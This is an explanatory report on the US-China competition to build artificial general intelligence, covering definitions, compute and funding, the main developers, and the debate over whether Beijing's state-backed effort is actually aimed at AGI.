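# The US-China Race to Advanced AI: State Sponsorship and Control of the Results

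## What the two countries are competing for

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and companies in both countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the United States, private firms fund and carry out most of this work. In China, private firms also do much of it, alongside state funds, institutes and planning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A company could win the commercial race without its government gaining any say over what it had built, so the question of who builds AGI first is connected to the question of who would control it.

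### AGI and superintelligence

AGI most commonly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud, who used it to mean systems that could replace a human mind in nearly any kind of operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. People have since used it loosely for almost any very capable system.

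The common definition leaves open which people the machine has to match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychologists' tests for people, covering ten domains that include reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory especially weak; OpenAI has since replaced both models. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but they would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and report where the AI system falls among them. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample, while one in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. A government that promised to reach AGI first could mean either of these very different systems. If it announced success, its rival could disagree in good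 faith.

Superintelligence is a higher bar. It means AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field, and it remains hypothetical. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal reports that many leaders of the frontier labs, which train the most capable models of their time, expect models to keep improving at a predictable rate as developers make them larger. If they do, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers doubt this.

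### Why being first might matter

Arguments that the leader would gain a lasting advantage usually begin with AI research. A developer could run thousands of copies of a system that does an AI researcher's work, and those copies could help build a better system, which would speed up the research again. If that cycle ran fast enough, a few months' lead might become one that no rival could close. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three connected beliefs gained ground in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would seize lasting dominance. The last is known as "decisive strategic advantage".

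A lead in AI could also grow into dominance without runaway research. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies and tracked the gaps between leader and follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience and data that improve the AI, and the earnings pay for more hardware. Sytsma ran the model thousands of times under very different assumptions and found two stable patterns. In one, imitation and the slow pace of investment erode the lead. In the other, the feedback passes a threshold and even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance, with or without AI that improves itself. In the model, a follower gets far more for its effort if it acts while the gap is small.

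Sytsma's model assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human labour and that its developers can deploy it reliably, without misuse or loss of control. The model supports the claim that lasting dominance is possible if those assumptions hold, but it does not estimate how likely such dominance is.

The military argument rests less on modelling and more on fear. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that both governments see AI as potentially decisive for future military advantage, with uses from logistics to autonomous weapons. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the contest as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players would do better if they cooperated, but each has reason to defect. In its model, cooperation gives the highest growth, yet the two sides end up sabotaging each other.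 The rivalry becomes even less stable if an AGI breakthrough might yield "wonder weapons" or if a pre-emptive strike is possible. On this account, the mere belief that AGI will be decisive is dangerous, because a country that expects to lose everything has a motive to strike before its rival finishes.

Others doubt that the gains would be so large. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, describes five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Several of these could hurt the country that developed AGI first. Having AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, since the state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International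 Security* (2025), from Perry World House, includes a debate over whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. In the second case, a head start would provide much less security.

In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants had to debate what the United States would risk if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the advantage of being first would last. Their own views on this affected how seriously they took measures that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

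### What a frontier model needs

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Developers set these numbers through training, in which the model predicts the next piece of a text and software adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, repeatedly, over an enormous quantity of material. Later rounds reward the model for completing tasks such as fixing a program. Training a model and running it for millions of users both take a great deal of compute, the processing power supplied mainly by specialised chips.

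The American advantage is clearest in chips. As of May 2025, by Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips and China had about 15%. Washington also uses export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Smugglers get around these controls. Elliot Stewart (2026) of the research group Epoch AI notes in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest they moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Chinese firms are also learning to work without the restricted chips. The food-delivery company Meituan, for example, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

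The chips need electricity. American data centres now reach the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

Training data comes from the web, books, computer code, specialists whom developers pay to write examples, and increasingly from other AI models. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing it on an industrial scale. Governments also hold data that firms cannot get elsewhere, and some participants in the RAND exercise suggested giving American labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

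The two countries are more evenly matched in research talent. Segal writes that China trains nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented.

Money pays for everything else the two countries are competing for, and the gap in spending is very wide. *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2026) cites forecasts that the largest data-centre operators, most of them American, would make roughly $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, against about $57 billion for China's major internet platforms. Almost none of the American money comes from the government. Segal compares $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

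These differences have led the two industries to take different approaches. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes leading American labs as betting on superior hardware. It describes China, which is short of chips but has sustained state support, as organised around open development and rapid use of AI across its economy.

### The main developers

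| Developer | Country | Main models | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Maker of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Founded by former OpenAI staff |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini | Google's AI laboratory, with its headquarters in London |
| Meta | United States | Muse | Owner of Facebook and Instagram |
| SpaceXAI | United States | Grok | Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI |
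| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 | Began as a side project at a hedge fund |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud-computing group |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao, Seedance | The company behind TikTok |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Beijing start-up |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM | Spun out of Tsinghua University |

The Chinese half of the table could be much longer. Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, while the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul sees the number of Chinese competitors as a strength, since one or two failures would not remove China from the frontier. Having so many competitors also divides scarce chips among them.

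State institutes such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory work alongside these companies. Public and private efforts often overlap. For instance, a Tsinghua University laboratory and the company ModelBest jointly created OpenBMB, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis notes in *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B* (2026).

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading American labs mostly keep their models closed and sell access. Publishing a model's weights limits a government's control over it, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

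### The position in December 2026

American models lead. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in the top three positions on its index of general capability (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Recent estimates of the lag range from four to seven months, in a British government study reported by NDTV, to as much as nine months in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models in late October, but Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the models that people could download scored much lower. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, fell from third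 in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### Sponsorship, ownership and control

People often describe China's AI effort as "state-backed". The phrase can refer to several arrangements, and a government can have any of them without the others.

State sponsorship is government support for developers through money, compute, energy, purchases or protection. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concludes that the Chinese government's support contributed substantially to the success of the country's open-weight models but was not the only cause. Alibaba, a leading developer of such models, is publicly traded.

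State ownership is legal title to a developer, a share of it, or its models. It can come with little power. In August 2025, for example, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel as a passive investor, without a seat on the board.

State control is the practical power to decide what a developer builds, who may use it, and who may leave the firm or invest in it, regardless of who owns it. Segal has little doubt that the Chinese Communist Party commands China's technology sector, setting long-term strategy and steering private firms towards the government's goals even though their interests sometimes differ.

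Evidence of one arrangement is weak evidence of another. Neither a subsidy nor private ownership shows whether Beijing could order a firm to hand over its best model.

### Where the main views part

The most basic dispute is over what Beijing wants. The *AGI Memo* (2025) from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, put the United States ahead in technical performance but called the Chinese system "more organized to pursue AGI" in ambition, adoption and infrastructure. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. CNAS takes a position between the two, arguing that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. If Chan is right, an American crash programme to build AGI would be a race against a country that is mostly pursuing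 other goals.

If Beijing does want AGI, state backing could get it there sooner, or it could mainly spread money and chips across too many projects. Which is more likely bears on whether Washington should run its own effort. Segal warns that heavy government intervention could slow American innovation, and that the firms and the state have not yet reached a stable balance. The Pentagon, for example, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the military was using the company's model in operations against Iran. Public ownership might settle who is in charge, but people disagree about whether it would make the technology safer or concentrate too much power.

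RAND researchers modelled the choice of whether to race at all as a trade-off between the expected benefits of being first and dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. In their model, the incentives favour speed until governments build ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. How far Washington could trust such an arrangement depends partly on what American intelligence can learn about Chinese laboratories, and on whether the fear of China that drives US policy matches what is happening there.

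## The view that China's state-backed effort could reach AGI first

Two arguments support the view that China could reach AGI before the United States. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that the Chinese government wants AGI and is organising institutes, money and companies to get it. William Hannas, formerly a senior CIA expert on China, and Huey-Meei Chang, with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue that Chinese scientists are working on routes to AGI that American labs neglect, which would matter a great deal if larger language models turned out not to be enough to reach AGI.

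Johnson writes that success would close China's gap with American firms, while Hannas and Chang mainly want Washington to watch Chinese research more closely. None of them predicts that China will win. The stronger conclusion that China might reach AGI first comes from combining the two arguments.

### Johnson's reading of the official documents

According to Johnson, the Communist Party has pursued two aims since 2017: applying AI across China's economy and achieving breakthroughs in the most advanced models. In his account, wide use of AI brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs would free China from dependence on foreign technology and open the way to AGI. He rejects the view, held by many analysts, that Beijing cares mainly about the first aim.

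Johnson starts with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. According to MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive*, the plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Johnson points to its phrases about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and about AI with a strong ability to generalise. He takes them to show that general intelligence was a research goal from the start.

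In October 2018 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, convened the Politburo, its top leadership, for a study session on AI. Xi described AI as a strategic lever in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field. He did not use the term AGI, but Johnson argues that the speech presupposed it, because Xi asked for transformative breakthroughs in theory and for Chinese control of key technologies.

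Local governments were the first to adopt AGI openly as a goal. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote "general artificial intelligence", which Johnson calls the first systematic policy below the national level to treat AGI as achievable. The city planned to pool computing power from several cloud providers, create open training datasets, fund research on algorithms for large models and build platforms to evaluate AGI. It also wanted to explore new paths to AGI through "embodied" systems, which learn by acting in the world, and systems modelled on the brain.

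Other places followed. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of general AI that drew over 120 companies. Anhui province co-hosted another that attracted more than 300 teams. Winners who set up in the province could qualify for subsidies. In April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme of AGI tasks and divided the field into five parts: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

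Days later Xi held another Politburo session on AI and told his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The session came a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and Johnson interprets Xi's speech as a tacit endorsement of the view that AGI is within reach. In June the industry ministry ordered its units to coordinate the development of general-purpose and industry-specific large models.

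The last step in Johnson's sequence is the AI+ plan, which the State Council (2025) issued in August. Its targets run to 2035:

- By 2027, smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, should exceed 70% penetration. AI should also be broadly integrated into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation.
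- By 2030, the figure for devices and agents should exceed 90%.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

Johnson links these targets to AGI, but they measure adoption, and the term AGI does not appear in the plan. The measures that would help someone trying to build AGI come later, under basic capabilities. There the State Council supports work on new model architectures, pursuit of several technical paths at once, very large clusters of AI chips, long-term "patient capital", and more freedom for young researchers to explore unknown parts of the field.

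### The new whole-nation system

Johnson's argument depends more on the policy behind the documents than on any one of them. He calls this policy the "new national system", which others translate as the "new whole-nation system". It mobilises ministries, local governments, institutes and companies to support technologies that the Party has chosen. The 2017 plan already included the principle of using the socialist system to concentrate resources on major AI projects, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *China AI Strategy*.

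The Party's leaders set the goals. In October 2025 the Central Committee approved its priorities for 2026 to 2030, and the legislature was then to turn them into a more detailed five-year plan, as CSET explains. Ministries and provinces write their own plans to match. For AI+, the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, coordinates the work, and each region adapts it to local conditions.

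Money for China's AI effort comes from many bodies. The National Natural Science Foundation funds basic research, cities and provinces subsidise institutes and start-ups, and banks lend to technology firms. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new five-year plan, that some big banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%. The state also buys products itself, and Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in the same collection that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids.

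Central planners decide the layout of China's data centres, while local governments, telecom operators and cloud companies such as Alibaba build and run them. Under a project called "East Data, West Computing", data centres in the interior, where land and electricity are cheaper, serve the richer coast. Planners also want a national platform that sends work to centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says they need one because mobilising every province at once produced a good deal of waste. Local officials raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether there was enough power or demand, and many companies and agencies kept their own small facilities, all competing for the same scarce chips.

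State institutes and companies share the research. Ben Murphy of CSET says that China relies far more than the United States on state universities and institutes, rather than corporate labs, for scientific breakthroughs, and that Chinese companies have trouble putting these breakthroughs to use. The new five-year plan therefore gives leading firms more freedom to choose technical routes and partners on state-funded projects. The institutes can take on work that has no early customer. In Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence describes the academy's job as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do".

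Companies then put the technology to use, guided more often by incentives than by orders. Sun finds that the state does not direct firms to build specific models. Subsidies, cheap power and public contracts make it profitable for them to follow the government's priorities before they have to. Zhipu, for instance, adapted its GLM models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts had come to depend on doing so.

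This arrangement is looser than the "single, state-directed project" Johnson describes. Such incentives work well when officials can see whether a firm has complied, for example by using a Chinese chip. Progress towards AGI is harder to reward, since nobody agrees on the route or on how to tell who is closest.

### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The clearest case of the Chinese state paying for AGI research is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020. The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology back it, and Peking and Tsinghua universities are partners. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, BIGAI is the only Chinese AI lab that openly makes AGI its sole mission.

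Its founder and director is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist who returned to China after many years at the University of California, Los Angeles. CSET reports that he recruited some 30 leading scientists who had trained at top American and British universities. Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme through which China developed nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

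BIGAI chose not to build very large language models like OpenAI's. BIGAI's *About Us* describes its approach as "small data, big tasks" and says it draws on cognitive science and developmental psychology. Zhu wants an agent that learns as a child does, by doing many different things, and that needs much less data than a language model. In an interview that Yuan (2025) summarised in *Song-Chun Zhu*, he said that general AI must be able to complete an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions from its own values instead of only reacting to data.

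The institute's best-known creation is Tong Tong, a simulated child whose development Zhu describes in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Tong Tong began in a small room with a table of toys, where it learned to pick up and stack objects. The researchers then gave it a larger room, a furnished apartment, a family, a kindergarten and finally a simulated town. In the town it has to solve more abstract problems, such as finding out who was responsible for an incident by dealing with different residents.

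Zhu calls Tong Tong the first AGI agent, but that claim depends on his own idea of AGI as an agent that keeps learning and growing. Tong Tong does household chores in a simulated apartment, which is far from matching people across most cognitive tasks. Zhu also introduced the Tong Test for measuring progress, basing it on the tests psychologists use for infants. BIGAI is good evidence that the state will pay for an unusual approach to AGI, but it doesn't show that the approach works.

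### Brains, robots and a simulated city

BIGAI is one of several such efforts. Huang Tiejun lists three paths to AGI: models trained on large datasets with a lot of compute, embodied models, and brain emulation. American labs have put most of their money into the first. Hannas and Chang have spent years documenting Chinese work on the other two.

The brain-inspired route is the older one. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021), Hannas and Chang describe a state-backed plan to gain a "first-mover advantage" by modelling human cognition. Researchers study how the brain perceives and reasons, try to reproduce those processes in software, and use AI to study the brain. Hannas and Chang trace these efforts to at least 1999. The government's long-term science plan of 2006 put brain science and cognition among its top research priorities, nine years before AI first appeared in a ministry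 notification.

The embodied route is newer and now has much more official support. Its advocates argue that language models are limited because they learn from people's descriptions of the world and have no direct experience of it. An embodied system acts through a robot, vehicle or simulated body, observes the result and adjusts. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of factory robots that move around an assembly line, switch from building a sports car to building a truck, and share what each has learned with the others. In theory, such systems should invent fewer facts, because they can observe when they are wrong, and should have far more to learn from.

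The study traces this idea from Beijing's 2023 measures to the premier's annual report to the legislature in March 2025, which for the first time listed embodied intelligence among the technologies the government would develop. By then some ten provinces and municipalities had included embodied intelligence or intelligent robots in their own work reports. In October 2024 China's National Library of Standards made the link to AGI explicit in a guide that grades embodied systems by stage of development, with AGI as the final stage.

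The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reached a cautious version of the same conclusion, that lasting leadership in embodied AI could, in theory, put China ahead in the race to AGI. Hannas and colleagues also caution that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI, and that it is hard to tell how much of this research will speed up AGI and how much will only produce better robots.

The most ambitious project is in Wuhan, an inland city of major universities and factories. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the two efforts behind it. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to bring AI into the city's industry and research. In 2022 Peking University helped set up a second institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist,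 to build a "large-scale social simulator".

The simulator combines data about individuals, groups and public services to create a virtual society of millions of people. Its designers give the simulated people values, let them interact in a three-dimensional copy of the environment, and observe what happens over time. Officials could use it to test a policy before trying it on real residents, monitor people's movements, or get early warning of trouble. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024.

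Hannas and colleagues think the simulator is also a way to develop AGI. As the AI helps run more of the city, it would receive more information about how people really behave, learn from it, do its job better, and so be given more to do. The developers would build in the Communist Party's values from the start, to direct what the AI explores and learns. If the project succeeds in Wuhan, Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend it to the rest of the country.

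The study shows that the institutes, computing centres and plans exist. It reports no test in which an AI became more generally capable by learning from the city, so the most important step remains a hypothesis. The city's computing power was also modest. Its AI Computing Center, which hosts the Institute of Automation's large model, reached 400 petaflops in September 2024, roughly equal to 400 Nvidia H100 chips and a tiny fraction of what the biggest American data centres hold.

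### The advantage of several routes

Hannas and colleagues write that Americans who argue for an AGI race usually assume that winning means putting ever more resources into large models, and they give other approaches little support. Chinese institutions are investing in several approaches, and progress in one can help another. This gives China little advantage if larger language models are enough for AGI, but China may already have spent years working on whatever else AGI turns out to need.

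A state can also wait longer than a company. Private labs have to keep raising or earning money, which favours work that leads to products. The Chinese government has supported brain science for two decades without needing it to produce a profitable AI system, and the AI+ plan's "patient capital" would apply the same approach more widely.

This advantage may not be decisive. Governments can also be patient with bad ideas, and patient funding is not unique to China. Zhu and Wu Zhiqiang, who lead the Wuhan simulator project, both received many grants from American defence agencies while they worked in the United States. The argument also assumes that language models will reach a limit. In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues pointed to these models' limited reasoning and poor ability to generalise, but the leading models have since become much better at reasoning.

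The routes to AGI may overlap. Mu-ming Poo, who heads a major Chinese neuroscience consortium, expects a language model to serve as the brain of a robot. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University wants to combine large models with explicit knowledge of the physical world. If AGI comes from such a combination, China would still need excellent large models and the chips to train them, and the United States has the advantage in both.

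### From official wording to a funded programme

Johnson infers from phrases in official documents that China has a funded programme aimed at AGI, and this inference is a weak point in his argument. The five-year plan that China's legislature passed in March 2026 is the best test of that inference, because it came after his article and guides policy until 2030.

AI is prominent in the plan. In DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. AGI appears only in part of one sentence, which encourages innovation in agents, embodied intelligence and other areas, then calls for exploring "development pathways" towards AGI. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, concludes that Beijing regards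 AGI as worth researching over the longer term but does not want to stake the country's future on it.

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) nevertheless calls this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That claim is hard to reconcile with Johnson's article, which quotes a phrase from the 2017 plan containing the same Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. But Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI.

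The Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence". CSET's translators chose the second meaning for Yuan's interview with Zhu, explaining that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean AI with a broad range of abilities, not AI that resembles human cognition. A provincial competition for "general AI" applications may therefore be about finding uses for chatbots. BIGAI, however, uses "AGI" in its English materials and describes in detail the humanlike agent it wants to build. Always translating the term as "AGI" makes Chinese policy look more unified than it is, so readers have to judge each document by its contents.

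English summaries can use the term "AGI" where the Chinese title does not. In their Wuhan study, Hannas and colleagues refer to the National Natural Science Foundation's 2025 "AGI Guide", but the title they give in their later study is about "explainable, generalizable next-generation AI". The foundation does ask for research on humanlike learning, which is relevant to AGI, but this does not commit it to building AGI. Johnson cites the statement by Alibaba's chief executive that "AGI is a certainty" as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but Geopolitechs cautions that such remarks often reflect personal views and that companies may have no shared definition of AGI. Zhu himself says that most people in companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds.

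A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that China's five-year plans usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders, so even a brief mention of AGI will direct state resources. This is plausible, but it does not settle where the resources would go. An official who wants to show progress on AGI by the next review might find it easier to open a robotics park than to support ten years of uncertain research.

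Among the funded work, BIGAI, the Wuhan simulator and parts of the Beijing and Shanghai programmes clearly aim at AGI. Neither Johnson nor the CSET researchers identify a central programme with AGI as its objective, its own budget and deadline, and priority access to the country's best chips. One could exist in secret, but Geopolitechs attributes foreigners' occasional speculation about a hidden Chinese "Manhattan Project" to a lack of information. The absence of a known programme weakens Johnson's argument more than Hannas and Chang's, because theirs requires only a few well-funded institutes that keep working on ideas the American labs have passed over.

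## The view that Beijing is not racing to AGI

China has no known central AGI programme, and some specialists on Chinese technology policy think this is because Beijing does not want one. They think the government values AI mainly as a way to improve factories, hospitals and public services, and that China's AGI enthusiasts mostly run private companies. Kyle Chan, who told Congress in April that AGI is not the policymakers' goal, has set out this argument most fully. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made a similar case in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu, who leads on China and AI policy in his office, have used the argument to criticise American companies.

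Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by Derek Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), says AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most. But he thinks they see it as something that helps a huge number of industries, while Americans judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer.

### Efficiency, adoption and robots

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

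Efficiency matters because Chinese labs have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. Many of the Chinese labs build "mixture-of-experts" models, which need less compute to run because they use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They also use quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. Alibaba's techniques can halve the memory that its Qwen models need. Chan accepts that distillation from American models may explain some of the Chinese labs' success, but not all of it, since the labs also publish innovations that American AI leaders recognise as genuine.

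Most leading Chinese developers give their models away to win users, then sell services around them. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent. Chinese companies are also putting AI into physical products. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone with an assistant that can operate apps for its owner, although such phones have had trouble getting access to WeChat and other major apps. Chan told the House committee that the robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

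Chan attributes this pattern partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. The shortage makes it hard to infer the companies' goals from their efficient models, because a lab that wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips would also work hard on efficiency.

Robots are just as ambiguous. Embodied AI has commercial uses, but Hannas and colleagues found that many Chinese researchers also see it as a path to AGI. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, describes a similar path in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

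Schmidt and Xu argue that American technology firms are distracted by AGI while China gives priority to near-term applications, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In a reply to Schmidt, CSET agreed that American companies focus too narrowly on large language models. But it objected that China had "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and was pursuing both AGI and wider use of AI. CSET is right that China can do both, but the state projects it refers to are small compared with what American companies spend on AGI.

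China may not be ahead in adoption either. CSIS compares three surveys that give contradictory answers:

- In a 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65% of American ones. American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing it.
- In a McKinsey survey from March 2025, the two were almost level, with 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America.
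- In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3% in the United States.

China's clearest lead is in factory robots, with about 2 million in operation in 2024 against fewer than 400,000 in the United States. The surveys are consistent with Chan's claim about what Beijing wants, since a government can prioritize adoption without being especially good at it. But they weaken the case for treating China as a model for American firms.

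### AI+ as a plan for adoption

Johnson treats the AI+ plan as a step towards AGI. Chan and the Wire China essay treat it as a plan to get more people and businesses using AI. Under the plan, ministries and local governments are to bring AI into fields from industry to public welfare, and they could meet its targets with systems that fall far short of AGI.

*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) compares AI+ with "Internet+", a 2015 initiative to spread internet technology through industry and public services. "Nobody 'won' the internet," Chan writes. He thinks the important thing was which country made the best use of it over the long run, and that Beijing sees AI in much the same way.

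Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke connect the plan to China's wider effort to depend less on low-cost exports. Its leaders hope AI will help bring the innovation and growth to replace them. In 2024 Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that, according to the account in The Wire China, matched the performance of the leading Western models. Beijing responded by putting more effort into getting companies to use the technology. A government racing to AGI might instead have concentrated its resources on the strongest lab.

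The plan never mentions AGI. Its support for basic AI research and computing would help a lab trying to build AGI, but a government that only wanted better factory software would also have reason to include these measures. The timetable is more informative, because officials who expected AGI within a few years would have little reason to set targets for the gradual spread of AI up to 2035, unless they were following the usual habits of Chinese planning.

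Chan also discounts the few official texts that use the Chinese term for AGI. The term appeared in the official summary of a 2023 Politburo meeting, and an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, later explained that it meant "general" AI as opposed to systems for specific tasks. But the article supports his reading less than he suggests. The passage he quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as reasoning in a humanlike way and solving unfamiliar problems creatively, which is very similar to what American labs mean by AGI.

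### How close Beijing thinks AGI is

A government has less reason to race if it doubts that AGI is near, or thinks it could catch up quickly after coming second. Chan finds both attitudes in China. Chinese technology leaders rarely predict AGI as soon as their American counterparts do, and official documents give dates for adopting AI but not for a sudden leap in what it can do.

Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said at a Tsinghua University conference in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works. He gave electric cars as an example. If he is right, letting American companies pay for the expensive first attempt could be a sensible strategy.

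Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers think today's methods are a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. According to the journal American Affairs, perhaps the most influential Chinese view is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, an idea that Kai-Fu Lee popularised in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

Beijing's behaviour offers some support for this view. At a Washington event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the contest had not already done more damage to relations between the two countries. He said that if he were Xi and heard what some American labs were saying about transforming the economy, he would find even a slim American lead almost intolerable. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) took the question as a sign of how differently the two governments think,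 with Chinese policymakers far more concerned with spreading AI in the near term.

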